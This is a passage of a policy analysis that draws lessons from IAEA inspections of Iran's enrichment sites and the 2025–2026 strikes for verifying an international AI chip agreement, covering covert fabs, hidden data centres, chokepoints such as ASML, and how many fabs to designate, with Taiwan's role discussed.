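In February 2026 the IAEA asked again to visit the enrichment plant. Iran answered that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", and did not say where it was. The IAEA then repeated an offer to examine the plant's design in Tehran instead. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), by 13 November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security concludes the same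 in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed those tunnels also held a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

Under the 2015 rule this plant would have been illegal even if fully declared, because it was not at Natanz. The case also shows why declarations of chip fabs should be specific, since "a new fab in Hokkaido" would tell inspectors very little. A declaration should give coordinates and floor plans, and inspectors should visit before the first machine arrives.

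### The tunnels beside Natanz

Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain, is about two kilometres south of the Natanz plants. In 2020, after an explosion destroyed its surface workshop for assembling centrifuges, Iran announced that it would build an underground hall near Natanz for the same purpose. Work on the mountain began late that year. A smaller tunnel complex nearby dates from 2007. According to *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025), Iran has not declared either complex as a nuclear site, and inspectors have not visited either. Grossi told reporters in Washington that when he asked what the tunnels were for, Iran told him "it's none of your business" (Al-Monitor, 2025).

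Whether the tunnels count as part of "Natanz" depends on where the site's boundary is drawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023) placed the mountain that contains them just beyond the site's southern fence. By April 2025 Iran was building a wall around the mountain that joined the one around the enrichment plants. *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, found that Iran had completed the wall by September and was adding a fence behind it.

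An assembly hall would not by itself have broken the one-site rule, because assembling centrifuges is not enrichment. An enrichment hall under the mountain would clearly have been a breach until January 2026, when the deal's limit on production units was due to lapse. After that, if the deal had survived, Iran could have argued that the shared wall made the mountain part of the Natanz site. The other parties would have had the better argument, since one side shouldn't be able to enlarge a permitted site by building a wall. A chip agreement could avoid this dispute by attaching a dated map of each designated fab.

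Nobody outside Iran knows what is in the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain now. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) examined six years of radar and optical images in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). It found more road traffic in 2026 than ever before, new concrete at the entrances, and signs that work had moved from digging to fitting out the interior. CSIS suggests Iran may be building the assembly hall it announced, an enrichment plant, or workshops for weapons research. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could not confirm or refute this, but it doubted the site was ready to enrich. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) says that in September Grossi also reported movement outside and said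 he did not know what was happening inside.

### What the loss of access has changed

According to CSIS, Iran's president said in September 2025 that satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should come and check. He was right about the images, but his government has kept inspectors out.

Iran reduced inspectors' access in two stages. In February 2021 it again stopped applying modified Code 3.1. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites, and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. From then on the IAEA could count the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow but not those that Iran had made and put elsewhere. After the strikes of June 2025, inspectors could not return to the enrichment plants either. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November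 2026, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The IAEA now can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether Iran is still enriching. Even the figure of 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent is an estimate for 13 June 2025. Renewed access wouldn't fully restore the missing information. If inspectors found only 420 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the rest was under rubble or in another tunnel, without seals or camera records to help them.

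The stockpile also makes a hidden plant more dangerous, because even a very small plant could quickly produce enough for a bomb. A single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, at about 6.1 SWU each, does roughly 1,060 SWU a year. It would need 4.7 years to produce enough for a bomb from natural uranium, but about three weeks, assuming no losses, from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. Albright and Burkhard judged before the war that Iran could secretly install a few thousand advanced centrifuges, many times the number in one cascade.

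### Could anyone hide a fab?

A normal leading-edge fab would be almost impossible to hide. TSMC planned more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom for the first three phases of Fab 18 in Tainan. Its first Arizona fab needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity and around 18 million litres of water a day before recycling.

However, a cheat wouldn't need a fab that large. On the same assumptions as the earlier diversion example, 1,000 wafers a month would yield about 20,000 accelerators. Suppose each wafer needed 20 exposures on an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest layers, and the machine handled 160 wafers an hour:

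1,000 × 20 ÷ 160 = 125 hours a month

One EUV machine could do this with plenty of time to spare. Based on scaled-down power use from Arizona, the whole fab might draw 5 to 10 megawatts, about as much as a modest data centre, and it could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. IBM made a 2-nanometre test chip at a research centre in Albany, New York, in 2021, so small lines can run advanced processes, although making reliable chips every month is much harder.

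The machines and the people would be harder to conceal than the building. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and it sold 44 in 2024 to a handful of customers. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in dozens of containers, so a missing one would be hard to overlook. The machines also need regular service and replacement parts, including a mirror that slowly gets dirty from the tin used to make the light. Without these, a diverted machine would probably lose output within months. The fab would also need hundreds of other specialised machines for etching, coating and measuring wafers, most of them from a few American and Japanese firms.

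Even a company with government support can struggle to staff a fab. TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab by about a year, partly because it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. A secret fab would need many of the same people, and their former colleagues might notice they had gone.

An undeclared fab would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its accelerators. If each one used eight stacks, as Nvidia's Blackwell does, 20,000 accelerators a month would take 160,000 stacks. Either SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would have to lose track of a very large order, or the cheat would have to build a secret memory plant too.

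### Why hidden data centres come first

Koopmanschap and Barten rule out covert frontier fabs today because such fabs are too large and complex, and they think this will probably stay true in the coming years. Based on the arithmetic above, complexity seems to be a stronger reason than size.

They expect the obstacle to weaken as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to break an agreement. If a violation took 100,000 of today's best accelerators, a cheat would need a good fab. If it took 1,000, a small, inefficient fab with poor yields and an older process might be enough. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium similarly reduces the work left for a secret enrichment plant, so a smaller plant might be enough.

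But a cheat who needs fewer chips can also run them in a smaller building. At any given threshold, the fab that makes the chips is larger and easier to find than the data centre that runs them, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden data centres will become a problem before hidden fabs do. They estimate how visible data centres of different sizes would be, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

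| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite would see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers on a fairly small building | Good, unless the owner disguises it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

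An owner who worked to hide a cluster might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would probably be difficult. On the order of a million chips are unaccounted for in public records, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The estimate for 10,000 H100s rests on one analysis, in which a classifier trained on satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Still, hidden data centres seem likely to become a problem before hidden fabs, because a cheat who already has chips doesn't need a fab.

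A hidden fab would matter more in the long run. If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would mainly have to find chips made before the agreement began, which would gradually fail. A secret fab would keep replacing them. Governments should therefore put most of their early effort into finding data centres while continuing to track chipmaking machines, which Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend as the threshold falls.

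### Chinese chipmaking without EUV

The weakest part of the case against covert fabs is its reliance on ASML. The Dutch government has never allowed the company to sell an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, yet SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips there with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It exposes some layers several times to print lines too fine for a single exposure. In December 2025 TechInsights reported that Huawei's newest phone processor used an improved version of this process that was still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

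A search for secret fabs that tracked only EUV machines could miss one that made useful AI accelerators. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI accelerator of 2020, on a 7-nanometre process that used only DUV machines, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s.

DUV machines are much more common, and many fabs use them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The sample agreement requires parties to declare only production lines of the 7-nanometre class or better. A company could set up a 7-nanometre process in a fab that everyone believed was making 28-nanometre chips. This seems a more likely way to cheat than building a fab inside a mountain, because the building, staff and power supply would already have an innocent explanation. Inspectors would need occasional access to any fab with the more capable DUV machines, which would add many sites to their list.

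Owners can also hide who controls a plant. Bloomberg reported in August 2023 that the Semiconductor Industry Association had warned its members that Huawei was buying or building plants under other companies' names. If so, an American supplier might have sold to Huawei without knowing it, even though the buildings were visible.

China is also trying to replace ASML's machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted one by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 may be optimistic, since ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production. Some recruits worked under false names,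 and the public learned of the machine only months after it was finished, so China can evidently keep a large chip project secret for some time.

HBM may also become less of an obstacle to undeclared production. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next Ascend accelerators would use memory of its own design. If Chinese firms can make such memory in volume, watching SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will no longer be enough to track the HBM supply.

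China has not shown that anyone can run a secret accelerator fab, though. SMIC is a public company with well-known plants, and Huawei advertises its accelerators. Both have had years of state support and a large domestic supply of engineers. Their progress is a bigger problem for an agreement that China refuses to join than for one it joins and then tries to cheat on.

### Fabs in countries outside the agreement

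A country that never signed could build a fab openly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that a coalition that controlled the supply chain could still contain it. Members would refuse to sell the country AI chips or the equipment for making them, and its existing chips would wear out. Members would also monitor their own data centres so that it couldn't rent computing from abroad. They would forbid their citizens to help it with banned research, since a few experienced engineers could advance a small programme a long way.

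Countries that joined would get rewards, such as supervised use of the coalition's computers and help with the cost of monitoring. A country that stayed out and moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters.

Withholding chipmaking machines and servicing should work against most countries. If Brazil wanted a leading-edge fab, it would have to buy nearly every important machine from coalition members and would need their technicians to keep the machines running. South Korea would be much harder to contain, because it already has Samsung's fabs and two of the three main HBM makers. The coalition could stop servicing Samsung's EUV machines, but losing Korean memory would hurt its own accelerator production.

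China is the hardest case, and the argument depends on assuming that it joins the coalition. The team says that if China, the United States and their close allies were all members, other countries would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. It describes China's attempts to copy the supply chain as slow. That was fair for EUV but less so for accelerators, since Huawei already ships hundreds of thousands a year, although some have used TSMC's dies. A coalition without China could slow Chinese production and keep it a few generations behind, but it could not bring that production close to zero by withholding equipment.

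The team points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue dangerous technology, and neither is reassuring. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Iran reached 60 percent enrichment despite sanctions and sabotage. Withholding supplies should work better against chips, since a leading-edge fab constantly needs replacement parts and its products soon become outdated, while highly enriched uranium lasts indefinitely. But a country outside the coalition could improve its algorithms without a fab. The team accepts that this might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years.

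### Evidence that would change the assessment

For now, a secret fab making frontier accelerators looks very unlikely. The clearest sign of one would be an accelerator that no known fab could have made. Governments could pay teardown firms such as TechInsights to examine chips from smugglers and seized servers, and compare the results with the production records.

A Chinese EUV machine that produced saleable chips would also matter, especially if its maker sold the machine abroad. A small research line that maintained good yields for a year without visits from foreign suppliers would matter too, because it would show that a covert fab could keep running without their help.

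Governments could also test how well they find fabs by giving analysts unlabelled satellite images and power records for a region with several chip plants and asking them to pick out the leading-edge lines. Nobody seems to have published such a test. If the analysts confused 7-nanometre fabs with 28-nanometre ones, an agreement would need inspectors at many more plants from the start.

If Iran lets the IAEA back in, inspectors could compare what they find at Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain with what outside analysts inferred from satellite images. A working enrichment plant at either site would mean that years of close monitoring by satellite and by several intelligence services had not been enough to establish what was inside.

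## Does concentrating production make an agreement safer or more fragile?

The 2015 deal kept Iran's enrichment at Natanz, where inspectors could count the centrifuges and an air force could bomb them. Hidden plants, such as the one at Isfahan, are hard to inspect and hard to bomb. Designated chip fabs would be as exposed as Natanz, which might discourage cheating but would also leave the supply of AI chips open to attack.

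### Why Iran built inside a mountain

Iran dug the main halls at Natanz from the surface and covered them over. It put Fordow deep inside a mountain so that, by its own account, it could keep enriching if Natanz were bombed.

Keeping enrichment out of the mountain at Fordow meant that if Iran broke the deal, other governments could destroy the plant before it produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran would expect to fail and so have less reason to try, which strategists call deterrence by denial. But it also left Iran's whole programme within reach of governments that had threatened to attack it.

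Iran had good reason to worry about attacks on Natanz even before the war. The Institute for Science and International Security attributes the July 2020 explosion at the centrifuge assembly workshop there to Israeli sabotage. In April 2021 sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 percent there. In June 2021 a drone hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran later moved some of that work to Isfahan. Vulnerability to attack did not deter Iran from enriching to higher levels, and the attacks encouraged it to move work underground.

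### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Natanz on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war. A week later, the IAEA's director general told the UN Security Council that Israel had destroyed the site's substation, main power supply building and backup generators, and had apparently hit the main centrifuge hall with ground-penetrating weapons (Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*). The above-ground part of the pilot plant was out of action. At the time, the IAEA knew of no damage at Fordow, which was Iran's main site for 60 percent enrichment.

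Israel probably lacked the means to do much damage to Fordow. Long War Journal's *US strike inflicts "severe damage and destruction" on 3 Iranian nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that only the United States was generally believed able to hit the site effectively. The mountain therefore protected Fordow for nine days, until the United States struck. At its May 2025 capacity of about 8,400 SWU a year, Fordow could do roughly 207 SWU in that time, and turning 60 percent uranium into enough for one bomb takes about 62. That was in theory enough for three bombs, but Iran would first have had to rearrange the pipework and bring in enough feed, and nobody has reported that it tried.

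On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, bombs of about 13.6 tonnes designed to burrow before exploding. Twelve hit Fordow and two hit Natanz, according to an Associated Press report in PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. The crews aimed at Fordow's ventilation shafts. Iran had capped the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025), but the caps evidently did not protect them. Another attack the next day hit the access roads and one entrance, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025).

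Nobody could see the damage inside Fordow, but Grossi expected it to be "very significant" because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. There was more direct evidence at Natanz, where the Institute for Science and International Security overlaid an image of the bomb damage on one taken during construction and concluded that the two GBU-57s had probably gone straight into the enrichment hall. By November 2025 both sites were largely inactive. Earth still blocked Fordow's tunnels, and Natanz had no working power supply.

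Estimates of the effect on Iran's weapons potential varied much more. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025) described Fordow as destroyed and Iran's nuclear efforts as set back by years. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at only months, according to The Annapurna Express' *US strikes may have set back Iran nuclear program only months*. CFR's *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets* reports that the White House called that assessment "flat-out wrong".

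Later intelligence estimates fell between the two. In *U.S. strikes leave Iran's nuclear timeline largely intact, intelligence finds*, Stezhensky cites a Reuters report that Iran would have needed three to six months to make a bomb before the strikes and nine to twelve months afterwards. So wrecking three enrichment plants added only about half a year, presumably because Iran may still have the uranium it had already enriched.

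### What the 2026 war added

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's leaders, military bases and missile factories as well as what remained of the nuclear programme, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant on 3 March, and Iran reported further attacks on the site on 12 and 21 March. Israeli media said one March strike used bunker-busting bombs. Israel denied carrying it out, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Natanz strikes continue*. The IAEA's June report mentions no new attack on Fordow.

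None of this seems to have changed much. Murphy wrote in November that there had been no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025. After two months of fighting, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, according to The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

Bomb-makers are still competing with the builders of underground facilities. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test weapons that might reach deeper than the GBU-57.

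### Exposed and buried sites

Although the mountain did not save Fordow, it meant that only one country could attack the plant, delayed the attack by nine days and made the result less certain. Each of these effects would give a government worried about Iran good reason to prefer enrichment at Natanz.

The strikes are much weaker evidence about the 2015 rule, because they hit a programme that was no longer confined to Natanz. The rule had lapsed in practice when Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in 2019. In late 2024 the plant was making about 11 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent a month, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024). If Iran had still been obeying the rule, Israel could have hit nearly all of Iran's enrichment capacity on the first day, but would have had a much weaker reason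 to attack.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, drew a different lesson in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the June 2025 attack on Iran. He favours an international inspectorate for AI and thinks chip supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML. But the IAEA's main findings about Iran did not prevent the attack, even though almost nobody doubted them. Inspectors can establish how much uranium a country has enriched, but they have more trouble with what Brundage calls the "last mile", such as whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed on whether Iran's leaders had.

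The 2026 attack supports his point. It came during negotiations, and two days after it began, Grossi said the IAEA saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. The 2025 case is less clear. Credible inspection can give states a reason to attack as well as a reason to hold back, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement the day before Israel attacked.

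Inspections might also help an attacker choose targets. Iran now argues that the United States could use inspection data to plan further attacks, which is one of its stated reasons for keeping inspectors out. Fab owners would have less reason to worry about this, since anyone can already find TSMC's plants on a map. But inspectors would learn which buildings and utilities mattered most, and a government expecting an attack might expel them just when other parties most needed reassurance.

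Brundage thinks it is plausible that the 2015 deal would have averted the crisis if it had survived. If so, Iran's enrichment limits did more to prevent war than inspections alone could have. The equivalent for chips would be production limits that give governments time to negotiate. But he warns that the most dangerous steps in AI might take only hours or minutes, and no choice of fabs would help with those.

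### Disabling data centres and disabling fabs

The notes to Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, present the vulnerability of concentrated chips as an advantage. They recommend gathering AI chips into declared data centres partly because "consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and add that the prospect of such action should deter cheating. Another version of the notes, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses "destroy" instead of "disable". The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

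This reasoning works less well for fabs. Disabling the data centres a country was using to train a forbidden model would stop the training, but disabling a fab would only stop the production of new chips. The violator could carry on with the chips it had, much as Iran may still have its enriched uranium after losing its plants. An attack on a fab would help mainly against a country that needed many more chips than it owned.

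Attacking a fab would also do more harm than attacking a data centre. MIRI's researchers think a data centre can probably be shut down without much collateral damage, so they don't ask for data centres to be far from cities. But a fab employs thousands of people, stores toxic gases and makes chips for phones and cars. The attackers at Natanz stopped the plant by destroying its electricity supply, without having to reach the centrifuges. A fab would be at least as easy to stop that way, but an unplanned power cut can ruin the wafers inside.

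A gentler method is to disable the machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could do this to the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. An agreement could require each designated fab to have a shutdown procedure that its owner could reverse once the dispute was over. Negotiators would have to decide who could trigger it, and any remote switch would attract hackers.

The location of the fabs matters even more. Deterrence by denial works only if the country that breaks the agreement is the one that loses production. If China cheated and the others responded by shutting down TSMC's plants in Taiwan, they would mostly punish themselves. The threat of a shutdown would discourage China from cheating only if China depended on those plants or had designated fabs of its own.

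### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI logic dies, but that figure includes its Arizona plant, which now makes Blackwell wafers, so Taiwan's own share is somewhat lower. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

Taiwan, in turn, depends on the trade. Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*, reports that Taiwan's exports from January to August totaled $574.3 billion, up 44.2 percent. Data-processing machines, a category that includes AI servers, made up 33.5 percent of the total, or about $192 billion.

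Other plants could not easily make up for a stoppage. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Earthquakes are the most ordinary danger. TSMC estimated its losses from the January 2025 earthquake in southern Taiwan at about NT$5.3 billion, roughly $160 million. It had to scrap wafers but soon resumed normal production, so only a much worse earthquake would cause a long stoppage.

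A blockade could last longer, and it wouldn't have to damage a fab to disrupt production. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in recent years roughly a quarter to a third of its liquefied natural gas has come from Qatar. Those shipments have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, where the 2026 war disrupted traffic. Taiwan's export figures suggest that its factories coped, but a blockade of the island itself would cut off every supplier at once.

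Some people think this dependence protects Taiwan. They call its chip industry a "silicon shield" because an attack would cut China off from the chips and give other countries a strong reason to intervene. A list of designated fabs might strengthen the shield if it gave Chinese companies the right to buy from TSMC, but the list might also make controlling the island more valuable. It is very hard to predict which effect would be larger, and an agreement meant to reduce the risk from AI should not depend on the answer.

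Even without a war, host governments would gain leverage. Taipei or Washington could delay shipments from a designated fab during an unrelated trade dispute, and a country whose own production lines were all barred from making AI chips would have nowhere else to buy them. That would encourage it to build its own fab, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. US export controls have already had this effect on China. Hart attributes TSMC's Arizona expansion, now planned at ten fabs and two packaging plants, as much to geopolitical risk as to demand. A list of designated fabs that kept production in Taiwan would interrupt this attempt to spread the risk.

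### How Taiwan could take part

Taiwan's government ratified the NPT in 1970 but lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing the next year. Most governments no longer treat it as a party, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and still admits IAEA inspectors. MIRI's researchers propose something similar for chips. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the AI agreement and admit inspectors, perhaps through a formal arrangement, without joining as a state.

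The nuclear arrangement has survived for more than 50 years, but it depended on American pressure as well as inspections. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan end a secret weapons programme after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected. Taiwan could also manage without its nuclear industry, and closed its last operating power reactor in 2025, but it could not manage without its chip industry.

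The political terms would be harder too. The United States and China would be the first members of the draft's Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Beijing would therefore share control over Taiwan's most important industry, and Taipei would have no vote. Taiwan might accept international inspectors but refuse Chinese ones, and China might refuse to rely on inspections it had no part in. A workable compromise could give Taiwan a seat on a technical committee for fabs, under a name Beijing could tolerate, and let China's experts check the inspectors' records outside Taiwan.

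### One, three or ten designated fabs

A rough calculation shows what extra sites would buy. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance per year of an event that stops it for months. With one designated fab, the chance of losing all production at some point in 15 years is:

1 − 0.98^15 = 26 percent

With three equal sites, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is about 1 in 125,000. The chance that at least one stops during the 15 years rises to 60 percent, but each stoppage removes a third of output. These figures assume that the sites fail independently. That assumption would not hold for fabs in Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung, because one blockade could stop all three. It also would not hold for fabs in three countries that sent their dies to the same packaging plant.

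| Designated fabs | What the parties gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| One, in Tainan | One complex to watch, and one place to stop all lawful production | Supply that a single disaster can stop, and great leverage for the host |
| Three, in Tainan, Arizona and Shanghai | Supply that survives most disasters, and a fab at home for both the United States and China | Either country could leave the agreement and keep making accelerators |
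| Ten or more, adding Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and other TSMC fabs | Little dependence on any host, and room for newcomers | Full-time inspections at every fab, and many more lines with accelerator masks and experience |

A single designated fab would suit people who mainly want to be able to halt AI quickly, and they might not mind an interruption in supply. But a long interruption could also break the agreement. If an earthquake closed the Tainan fab for a year, American companies would press Washington to let Intel make accelerators on production lines where the agreement bars them, and Beijing would face the same pressure over SMIC. It would be hard to get governments that gave in to comply again.

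Designating ten or more fabs would avoid that problem but defeat most of the list's purpose. Shutting down production would require action in at least five places, and the rule would be little different from tracking.

Three or four sites under different governments seem the best compromise, with advanced packaging in at least two of them. The United States and China could each still leave the agreement and keep producing chips. That is a weakness, but neither is likely to sign without a fab at home. SMIC's older process would limit what China could do alone, at least at first.

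The parties could also name a reserve fab in advance. It could make accelerators only after inspectors confirmed that a designated fab had been out of action for, say, three months, and it would have to stop when that fab recovered. Even if the reserve fab already ran a suitable process, it would need five to seven months to deliver its first chips. Storing a sealed mask set with the inspectors would save a few weeks, and the inspectors could also hold a modest stock of finished accelerators for urgent needs such as replacing failed chips in hospitals.
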